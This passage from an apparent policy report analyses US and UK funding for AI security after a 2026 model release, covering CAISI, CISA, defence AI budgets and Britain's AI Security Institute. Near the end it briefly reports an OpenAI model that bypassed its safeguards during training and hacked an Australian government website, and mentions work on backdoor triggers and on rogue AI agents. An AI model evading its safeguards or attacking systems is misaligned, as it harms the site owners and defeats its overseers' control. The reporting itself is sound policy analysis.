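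Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment on hiring enough technical experts. Roll Call reports that the chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but didn't want the dispute over money to endanger the bill.

Transformer gives another reason, citing two people familiar with the talks. A House rule bars new bills from authorising more than a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, and the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. If this is right, members of the science committee couldn't have raised the figure much, however worried they were, and the ceiling is a rough sign of how much House appropriators were prepared to spend.

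The committee was more willing to add duties, and by voice vote it gave the office three more: developing standards for AI agents, supporting research into how models reach their answers, and tracking how far AI can do AI research without human help. The authorisation covering all of this would be $7 million less than the White House requested before Mythos.

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, it would not give CAISI any money, because it would authorise funding without appropriating it. Appropriators can ignore the authorised figure, as they did with Project BioShield. They can also fund an office that has no authorisation of its own, as they have done with CAISI for three years.

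There are still decent reasons to pass the bill, which could help the office last. The office has already changed its name twice, and because it exists only by administrative decision, a president can rename it again or close it. If it existed by law, either change would require Congress to act. A legal footing might also make recruiting easier, and supporters could cite the authorised figure each year when they ask appropriators for money.

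None of the AI bills that the science committee had approved had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped to combine them with other AI legislation for a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, a bipartisan group introduced its own bill to put CAISI into law in February 2026, after an earlier version cleared committee in 2024 but went no further, according to MeriTalk.

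### CAISI lost leaders and stopped publishing

While members of Congress were debating a larger role for CAISI, the administration was weakening the existing office. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

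In April the administration asked Congress for $5 million, partly so that CAISI could publish its evaluations. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of which model is best at breaking into power companies would help an attacker, and an executive order of 2 June had just called for a classified system for measuring models' hacking skills. The case is weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download and test. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI keep publishing results where possible, arguing that CAISI's public tests of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe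 software (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

The halt in published evaluations may also hurt CAISI's budget. After earlier shocks, funding lasted best where people used the results in ordinary years, and the evaluations were the part of CAISI's work that businesses and researchers could use. Without them, appropriators can't easily see what another $17 million would buy. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

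In November the Associated Press reported that the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials also said that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy over public explanation.

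Others think the arrangement could bring the office more attention and perhaps more money. The one large funding request for CAISI came from this White House, which is some evidence for their view. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House Science Committee that the office "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted enough money to attract experts for short "tours of duty", because AI companies pay so much more than the government.

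But the White House has no spare money for this. Its science office has had a flat budget of $8 million since 2025, so funds for CAISI still have to come through the Commerce Department's appropriation. The administration also passed up the quickest chances to help, because neither September's stopgap nor the November requests that Akin describes included an exception for AI testing. Close ties to one president could also become a liability under the next. CAISI survived the last change of president partly because it looked like a technical office, and it will be harder to defend as one if its findings seem to follow the White House's wishes.

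Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questioned what government testers are for if companies set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside firms. One good reason to have them is that a company can end an outside firm's access at any time. But CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, so this reason would be stronger if CAISI had a legal right to test.

### CISA's budget survived better than its workforce

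CISA is a much larger agency and is funded through the Department of Homeland Security. NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* reports that the department had no regular funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026 because Congress was fighting over the conduct of immigration agents. Anthropic announced Mythos on the 53rd day of this shutdown. The shutdown may have contributed to CISA's delay in getting access to the model, since an agency without funding has to suspend much of its ordinary work.

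Three weeks after Mythos, Congress was therefore still considering a funding bill for CISA's parent department. Such an opportunity is rare so soon after a shock, but the debate was about immigration, and the money was for a fiscal year already more than half over.

The White House's 2027 budget request proposed cutting CISA by $707 million, which would leave roughly $1.9 billion when measured against the 2026 budget of about $2.6 billion. Like the CAISI request, it predates Mythos. The combination is odd because the CAISI request would fund more people to find out whether models can attack targets such as water companies, while the CISA request would cut funding for the agency that helps those companies defend themselves.

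Senate appropriators rejected the cut. Their bill of 12 November would give CISA about $2.68 billion, which MeriTalk puts at $77 million above the 2026 level. That is a rise of 3 percent, or roughly nothing after inflation. The bill would also

- provide more than $60 million to hire people for critical posts
- keep at least ten regional offices open, with a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory
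- make at least $5 million available for testing civilian agencies' defences with AI, to help them secure their own AI systems and resist attackers who use it.

Only the $5 million clearly counts as AI security spending, and it amounts to about 0.2 percent of CISA's budget. The hiring money could matter more in practice. CISA has lost roughly a thousand people, and if each new employee costs $200,000 a year, $60 million would replace about 300 of them. (The cost per employee is an assumption, but even a figure half as large would leave hundreds of posts empty.)

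On money alone, the response to the SolarWinds hack narrowly passes the test of lasting investment. CISA's regular budget was about $2.0 billion in 2021, just after the hack. Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since then, so CISA needed about $2.5 billion in 2026 to keep up. It got about $2.6 billion, and its funding stayed above the 2021 level through five budgets and a change of president.

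Yet CISA has far fewer staff than it had two years ago, and they do most of its work, such as calling utilities, explaining which flaws to fix first and helping after an attack. A budget can pass the test while the agency's capacity shrinks, so an assessment of AI security spending should count staff as well as dollars. The proposed $707 million cut would fail the test on both measures, since it would take CISA below its 2021 budget even before adjusting for inflation.

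### The Energy Department and the MITRE centres

The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers and people with access to nuclear secrets, and CAISI has little of either. A company can't properly check whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the information it would need for comparison is classified. From 2024 Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The cost of this testing is hard to separate from the rest of a very large nuclear budget, so estimates of AI security spending tend to omit it.

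Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with warning people about a product. The Energy Department already has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. But a move would take CAISI out of an agency that industry trusts to write neutral standards, and its staff of a few dozen could easily be overlooked among the Energy Department's laboratories. H.R. 9363 only orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST but stay within Commerce.

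NIST has also paid others to work on AI. In December 2025, four months before Mythos, it announced $20 million for two centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. One centre does AI security work, protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The other works on AI in manufacturing, most of which is not security work. The $20 million was twice what CAISI gets in a year, so NIST could evidently fund AI work from its existing budget when it chose to.

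### What the midterm elections change

Patty Murray is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Rosa DeLauro its House counterpart, when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Both would rather finish the 2027 budget with their own majorities. Murray wants stopgap funding into January, according to Akin, and DeLauro prefers it to last until February, according to CBS News.

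This probably helps NIST. In April, DeLauro criticised the House's commerce and science bill for cutting research at NIST, NASA and the National Science Foundation (McKenzie 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). If Democrats restore the $119 million that the bill cuts from NIST's laboratories, appropriators could give CAISI the full $27 million without taking it from another laboratory. CISA also looks less likely to face the cuts the White House requested, because the Republicans who wrote the Senate bill had already refused to cut the agency.

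AI is a low priority for Democrats in the negotiations, however. They are arguing about the Iran war and the president's control over money that Congress has already approved. Murray and DeLauro are likely to demand limits on "pocket rescissions", in which the White House asks to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress can decide. That dispute matters to CAISI because appropriators gave it "up to" $10 million for 2026, so an administration that lost interest could spend less. Changing "up to" to "no less than" would protect the office without adding to the budget.

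The science committee will have a Democratic majority too. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop. In September Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Such requests are mostly about rules for companies, which wouldn't necessarily bring CAISI more work or money. For example, a bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November would require tests of powerful models but assign the testing to the National Security Agency.

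The new majorities will also need Republican help to pass a budget. If the two sides can't agree, they may extend the stopgap through September. CAISI would then stay at $10 million or less for a fourth year, and the 34 new posts would be delayed until the 2028 budget.

Even a full-year funding law might not bring the money quickly. Congress passed NIST's 2026 budget in January 2026 and told agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days, but NIST's plan was still under executive branch review in June, according to Gates and Szakal. If Congress passed a 2027 budget at the end of March and the next review took as long, CAISI would get its new money in August or September, leaving a few weeks of the fiscal year to hire anyone.

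## US military and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon has asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure in 2027, about 4,600 times what CAISI gets in a year. The intelligence agencies want $9 billion for AI chips. Nearly all of this money would buy computing for the agencies' own use. The $46 billion depends on a type of bill that Congress will probably not pass.

### Where the large sums are

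The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) makes the case for the $46 billion. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The military now buys AI processors in separate clusters as needs arise, which officials consider wasteful. They want a shared system of large computing centres in the United States and abroad, and smaller ones in containers for use in the field. They call the system government-owned, although some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

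Nearly two-thirds of the total, $29.5 billion, is for AI supercomputers and their supporting systems, under a plan that DefenseScoop calls the AI Arsenal initiative. The rest is $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment, according to *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, a report on the budget documents by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The data centre money is partly for secure rooms for classified work, and the equipment includes encryption devices. Both would help protect models from theft, so a small part of the $46 billion might count as AI security, but the breakdown gives no separate figure for it.

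Officials drew up the request before the war with Iran began on 28 February, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. It was therefore not a response to Mythos.

Current and former officials described the secret $9 billion plan to the New York Times in May, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip, which requires liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. The CIA and the NSA had too few of these chips on their classified networks to test or use those models. Classified networks must stay physically separate from the public internet, so cloud companies can't quickly convert ordinary data centres for this work, and the agencies would have had to wait even if the $9 billion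 had been approved immediately.

Congress still had to approve that money, but within seven weeks of the Mythos announcement the administration was already moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. The chip shortage had older causes, but officials saw it as more urgent in the months around the model's release. Mythos may have helped speed up a purchase worth 80 times CAISI's annual budget. The purchase was mainly for using AI, but it has some security value because agencies need computing capacity to test models.

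The White House also sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request on 24 June, mostly for defence and the costs of the Iran war. It included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without saying what that would buy, as Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out. (Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and wants more money for such software.)

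| Sum | What it would buy | Kind of spending | Form of the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $46 billion | Supercomputers and data centres for the military | Government's own use | Reconciliation request |
| $9 billion | Chips for intelligence agencies | Government's own use, with some testing | Secret request to Congress |
| $5.1 billion | "Cybersecurity and autonomy" | Unclear | Emergency request |
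| $2.4 billion | "AI-enabled deterrence", details classified | Unclear | Reconciliation request |
| $800 million | Computing capacity for intelligence agencies | Government's own use, with some testing | Moved from existing budgets |
| $500 million | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance | Mostly government's own use | Reconciliation request |

The $46 billion and the $9 billion may overlap, so adding up the table's figures could count some chips twice. None of the six amounts is clearly for AI security.

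### The programmes that are AI security

The NSA's AI Security Center is the clearest example of AI security work in the intelligence agencies. The NSA announced it in September 2023 and put it in the office that shares information about threats with defence contractors and technology companies. Its budget is secret. Its staff study how foreign attackers could steal or tamper with AI systems. In April 2024 they published advice with CISA and allied governments on running AI systems securely, including how to protect model weights.

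DARPA, the military research agency created after Sputnik, has funded AI security work more openly. In 2023 it launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The prizes totalled nearly $30 million, about a thousandth of the cost of the AI Arsenal initiative. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. The average task cost about $150. Eight months later, Mythos made this kind of repair work urgent.

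The challenge and the NSA's centre both began within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so an earlier jump may have helped to create them. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, had already started its TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave. DARPA's more recent SABER programme is building a team to attack the military's own battlefield AI and find its weaknesses.

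These research agencies last much longer than their programmes. DARPA has an annual budget of about $4 billion, but it usually ends a programme after a few years and expects someone else to use the results. A successful AI security programme at DARPA would usually end before it could pass the five-budget test of lasting investment, unless another agency took over and funded the work.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum was mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also gave the national security agencies more AI security work. It ordered them to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). They must also test the security and reliability of the AI they rely on, which must be "steerable, and controllable" (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*).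 A memorandum can't provide money. The emergency request followed 19 days later, but Lackey found no dedicated funding in it for the AI software that Trump's directives required.

The yearly defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, also creates duties without providing money. The 2026 act, which became law four months before Mythos, required the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering risks such as theft and tampering with training data. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes further provisions on supply-chain risk and critical technologies in the House and Senate versions of the 2027 act.

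The 2027 act has been unusually hard to pass. The House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, according to Texas Public Radio's *House passes Pentagon funding bill* (2026), and Senate Democrats blocked a version from reaching a vote. The law firm Holland & Knight still considers a final act likely in its analysis for The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The main disputes it lists include total spending, Iran, shipbuilding and the Pentagon's right to repair its equipment, but not AI security. Members of Congress may add technology proposals that can't pass on their own. That could give an AI security office a firmer legal basis.

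### Why the form of the money matters

The White House divided its 2027 defence request into about $1.1 trillion of regular appropriations and $350 billion of reconciliation money, which includes all $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation gives it more flexibility for large one-time investments, MeriTalk reports. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

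The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives several objections to funding defense through reconciliation. A stopgap law continues regular appropriations but not reconciliation money. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation act passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money it got from the act. Companies are also less willing to expand production when they can't count on another payment. The committee called it "a contradiction in terms" for the White House to request one-time money to start multi-year munitions contracts.

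The Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit its money from the 2025 act, so a programme can keep using those funds during a stopgap. The objection about stopgaps is therefore a little overstated. But once the funds run out, the programme has no regular budget for Congress to continue.

One-time funding suits AI infrastructure better than munitions, because the government only has to build a data centre once. But it has to pay for electricity and staff every year, and Nvidia typically releases a better chip every year. Replacing a fifth of the Pentagon's $29.5 billion in supercomputing equipment each year would cost about $6 billion, on top of electricity and staff. One-time funding suits AI security even less, because most of the cost of testing is salaries.

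Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the White House's one-time requests into regular appropriations. The table compares the original requests with the largest amounts named in *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

| Programme | One-time request | Amount in the Senate's regular bill | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-year munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
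| Golden Dome missile shield | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| F-35 fighter | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 44% |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | Up to $5 billion | Up to 9% |

After the first three rows, about $13 billion of the $69 billion remains, so the committee can't have moved all of the AI infrastructure money and probably moved little or none of it. The bill also adds as much as $5 billion for drone programmes and $5.3 billion for two space programmes, all of which the White House had asked to fund with one-time money. If those additions are part of the $69 billion, only about $3 billion is left for everything else. MeriTalk lists Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions among the programmes the committee would fund through annual appropriations, but not AI infrastructure.

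The committee was most generous to weapons already in production and much less generous to drones, although the Pentagon had requested nearly $55 billion for an autonomous warfare group that started with $225 million. New AI programmes may have the same difficulty, because they have few existing contracts or budget lines for appropriators to continue.

### Neither route looks promising for AI infrastructure

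Reconciliation was in trouble well before the midterms. In June two senior Republican appropriators opposed another reconciliation bill, according to Defense Daily's *McConnell*. In July the House voted 216 to 214 for a smaller budget plan, mostly for the Iran war, and left the main defence request for later. *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials were still pressing the case in August, when Emil Michael told Republican senators that preserving the American lead in AI would take significant spending.

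After the elections, Republicans had only a few weeks left in control of Congress. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was an "open question" whether they had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Five days later Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, ruled out reconciliation for the next year and spoke of "different vehicles" for the money (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). He had little choice, because Democrats are unlikely to use their majorities to pass a Republican defence package.

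Regular appropriations could still fund AI infrastructure, but it would have to displace other spending. The Senate's bill, at nearly $1.1 trillion, was still a draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). Coons expects the final total to be closer to $1 trillion, and the Democrat likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee has talked of a cap at that level (McDougall, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). That would still be more than the $901 billion for 2026 (The Straits Times, *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost*), but adding $46 billion for AI would take up nearly half of the increase.

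In the meantime, the Pentagon will probably operate under another stopgap funding measure. Representative Joe Courtney expects one to last into March, with exceptions that allow higher spending on urgent programmes, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Holland & Knight considers a year-long stopgap a distinct possibility. Under either stopgap, a new AI programme would need its own exception.

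### What classified budgets hide

The government publishes the total budget for the National Intelligence Program but not how much goes to each agency or project, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA tripled or cut funding for its AI Security Center after Mythos. The test of lasting investment compares later budgets with the one from before the shock, which is secret for this centre.

Published budget lines can also be hard to interpret. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* describes a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment" in the Senate's proposal for military space launches. Readers can't tell what the adjustment is for, though it is 210 times CAISI's budget. Scripps News puts the Pentagon's request for cyber operations at $20 billion, a total that doesn't separate spending on attacking foreign networks from spending on defending American ones.

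Public figures therefore understate American spending on AI security by an unknown amount. Congress may have secretly funded a large response to Mythos, and the lack of new public funding is only weak evidence that it didn't. Lawmakers on the relevant committees can see the classified figures, but they can't cite them in public when arguing for more money.

### The case for a defence home

The strongest reason to make the defence and intelligence agencies responsible for AI security is that they have secret information about how foreign state hackers work. The NSA also employs thousands of technical specialists, while CAISI has a few dozen staff. Some proposals would therefore have the NSA review new models.

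Defence budgets are also politically safer. The White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by $707 million and increase the Pentagon's by 42 percent. Democrats and Republicans disagree about how fast defence spending should grow, but few in either party want to cut it sharply. The $800 million for computing capacity shows that the administration can quickly fund an intelligence need it considers urgent.

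However, a growing defence budget doesn't protect every programme in it. Lackey notes that the military usually buys AI software with money from the same accounts that pay for training, maintenance and operations, and the Iran war drained those accounts in 2026. The Navy cut flight hours and training exercises. A small AI security office in the Pentagon might lose its funding during the next war, even if it were safe from a hostile budget director.

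### The case against

Intelligence agencies also use some flaws for spying, which gives them a reason to leave those flaws unrepaired. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool to exploit it. The tool leaked in 2017, and attackers used it in WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The NSA does disclose some flaws, and in January 2020 it said publicly that it had reported a serious one in Windows to Microsoft. The government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but models like Mythos could force it to make far more of these decisions.

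Adopting AI also tends to come before securing it. Trump's June memorandum revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions on national security uses of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. In December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Staff may find it hard to recommend a delay when their leaders want AI in use quickly.

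The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives developers another reason to be wary of AI security work based in the Defense Department. The intelligence agencies were more accommodating. In May they were finalising a contract with Anthropic that barred using its model on Americans' data and omitted the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". White House officials wanted the contract to be a template for agreements with other companies. The NSA may therefore be an easier partner for AI companies than the rest of the Defense Department.

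Even a cooperative NSA would be a poor substitute for CISA. The NSA mainly serves the military and other parts of the government, and the law restricts what it can do inside the United States. Most people who run water companies and hospitals have no security clearance, so the NSA would have to declassify any classified warning before they could use it. The agency is better suited to testing defences against foreign spies and helping AI companies protect their model weights. A civilian agency is better placed to give utilities unclassified advice and someone to call.

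## Britain and other governments

Britain announced new money for AI security in October 2026, less than seven months after Mythos and before the US Congress had approved any. This was a change of plan, because a year earlier the government had decided to freeze the budget of its AI Security Institute (AISI) until 2030.

### From a £100 million taskforce to a frozen budget

AISI was probably created because of an earlier capability jump. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce was partly meant to help Britain build and use foundation models, but it soon concentrated on their dangers, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government promised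 to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

Labour won power in July 2024. Within weeks it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

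The Treasury set AISI's budget that June in a spending review, which fixes departments' budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI got £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The plan also included up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. This was the first spending review after DeepSeek released R1, but the action plan came out a week before R1, so R1's release explains little of either sum.

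In October 2025 the science department published the yearly figures. DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". A flat £60 million would not do that for long. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the 2029/30 budget is worth

£60 million / 1.03⁴ ≈ £53 million

in 2025/26 money, 19 percent less than AISI had that year. With 2 percent inflation the loss is 16 percent. (Both rates are assumptions, and the pay of AI engineers may well rise faster than either.) To keep up with 3 percent inflation, AISI would have needed about £74 million by 2029/30.

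The freeze came even though DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. Of the nine organisations and programmes that the department listed, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were due to get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26.

### What the October package pays for

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for AISI, and £295 million for other defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget then added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control.

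| Item | Amount | Is it AI security? | Signs that it might last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Yes | AISI already has a yearly budget |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Partly | A new body with no record |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Mostly not | Useful in years without an attack |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | Yes | Part of a permanent agency |
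| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Yes | The Budget calls this a "first phase" |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Yes | A new unit with no record |

The total is £455 million, but only £290 million of it is clearly for AI security. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats, but would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. The £65 million is closer to ordinary biodefence. Some of it may be a response to fears that AI will help people make weapons, but the Treasury's description doesn't separate that part from the rest. The total excludes up to £200 million in credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the lab for using their models, because that isn't public money.

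The NERV Centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and other organisations. It will belong to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. The more ambitious Cyber Shield would, according to SecurityWeek, use AI agents to find and repair flaws automatically, and to detect and contain break-ins, across government and private networks. The Treasury did not say when the tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Oversight matters more than usual here because agents that can change a hospital's software could do a lot of damage themselves. Of the Shield's £60 million, £25 million is a challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies, so the Shield is partly industrial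 policy.

Other totals for the package are larger because they include spending on growth. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £700 million for AI altogether. Professional Security also mentions £154 million for cyber defences, which probably overlaps with the £130 million for the NERV Centre and the Shield.

### Is the new money for AISI lasting investment?

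HM Treasury's statement does not give the number of years that AISI's £120 million has to cover, so the yearly amount cannot be worked out from it. HM Treasury did give a three-year period for extra money for another body, the AI Economics Institute.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's yearly budget | Rise over the old plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years, 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million | 100% |
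| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million | 50% |

Three years seems the most natural reading, because the money would then run out when the existing plan ends. In all three cases, AISI would have far more money than before Mythos, even after inflation, while the extra money lasted.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, six days into Britain's 2026/27 financial year, when AISI's budget was £60 million. The test of lasting investment therefore covers the five budgets from 2027/28 to 2031/32. With 3 percent inflation, AISI would need just under £70 million in the last of those years to pass. If the £120 million is a one-time addition and AISI's budget returns to £60 million, it fails the test in the first year after the money runs out. But AISI would pass if the government made about £10 million a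 year of the increase permanent, which is much less than it is adding now.

Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, before the current plan ends, but AISI has already survived one change of governing party. It is arguably the best example so far of a capability jump leading to lasting spending on AI security. Its funding began in 2023, and if the current plan holds, it will complete its fifth annual budget in 2027/28.

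The test doesn't help much with the new bodies, because they start from zero. Experience from earlier shocks suggests that the NERV Centre is more likely to last, because a permanent agency will run it and organisations can use its results every week. A unit that is needed only when AI agents go out of control is easier to cut after a few quiet years.

### Which events led to the package

Ministers gave different reasons at different times. In April the security minister told a cybersecurity conference that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and that neither industry nor government could deal with such a threat alone (UK Government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). By 12 October the emphasis had moved to AI escaping control. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, cited "extraordinary predictions"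 from AI companies and their employees, and said the government took such warnings very seriously. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

The Treasury gave a more general reason for the October package, citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". News agencies pointed to specific events. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the money with security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. One of these, which came to light in September, involved an OpenAI model that bypassed its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

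A more visible scare came two days before the Treasury's statement. AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and governments and companies took sites offline to fix them. In Britain, 32 government services went offline temporarily, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The timing helped the chancellor, who wanted to announce cyber defences, but two days was too short for the flaws to have determined the sums.

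Some of the package was also already under way. The NCSC first announced the Cyber Shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). That was only a month after Mythos, so officials had probably started working on the idea earlier. The government had also run two pilots in which frontier models helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws in its own systems, so the NERV Centre extends earlier work.

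The purpose of each new item of spending gives a rough idea of which shock mattered for it. The £130 million for the Shield and the NERV Centre deals with the danger that Mythos revealed. The £40 million for rogue agents fits the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents much better. AISI works on both problems, so its £120 million can't be assigned to one shock. The largest item, £165 million for biosecurity, matches neither shock. Britain had published a biological security strategy in 2023, and the funding resembles a pattern Kingdon described, in which an older proposal gets its money when a window opens for something else.

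Britain provides better evidence than the United States that the events of 2026 led governments to spend more on AI security. The White House had asked for a larger CAISI before Mythos, so an increase there might have happened anyway. In Britain, the plan on record before Mythos was to freeze funding in cash terms. techUK judges that the Budget provided new money for AI security and cyber defence but repackaged existing money for quantum technology. The new money may have other explanations, however. This was John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, and he may have wanted to spend more on AI anyway. The technology industry had also asked for a larger AISI in its pre-Budget submission.

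### Why the Treasury could move faster than Congress

British departments know their budgets years in advance. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day spending until 2028/29 and capital investment until 2029/30. British budget rules count research as capital, so AISI's plan runs to 2029/30 even though much of its work depends on salaries. AISI can therefore offer researchers jobs without worrying about a government shutdown.

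Parliament still approves the money every year, but the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and members can't add spending. It has no equivalent of the US appropriations committees. If the chancellor decides at a Budget to give AISI more money, AISI will almost certainly get it. Healey's Budget came 204 days after Mythos. The nearest American equivalent, the president's request for 2028, is due about 300 days after it, and Congress can reject the request.

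Departments can also get money between Budgets. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament shows that the science department received about £40 million for AI projects in public services that the spending review had not included. That money was for using AI, but an urgent security programme could be funded the same way.

Leaving the decision to one ministry is an obvious weakness of this system. A shock that doesn't impress the Treasury may have no effect for years, because members of Parliament, unlike members of Congress, can't add money to a bill in response. The long-term plans are also less secure than they look, since DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money away from research that isn't producing results. AISI has no dedicated law protecting it, so a chancellor can cut it as easily as Healey expanded it. The next spending review, due in 2027, should show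 whether the Treasury intends to include any of the £120 million in AISI's regular budget.

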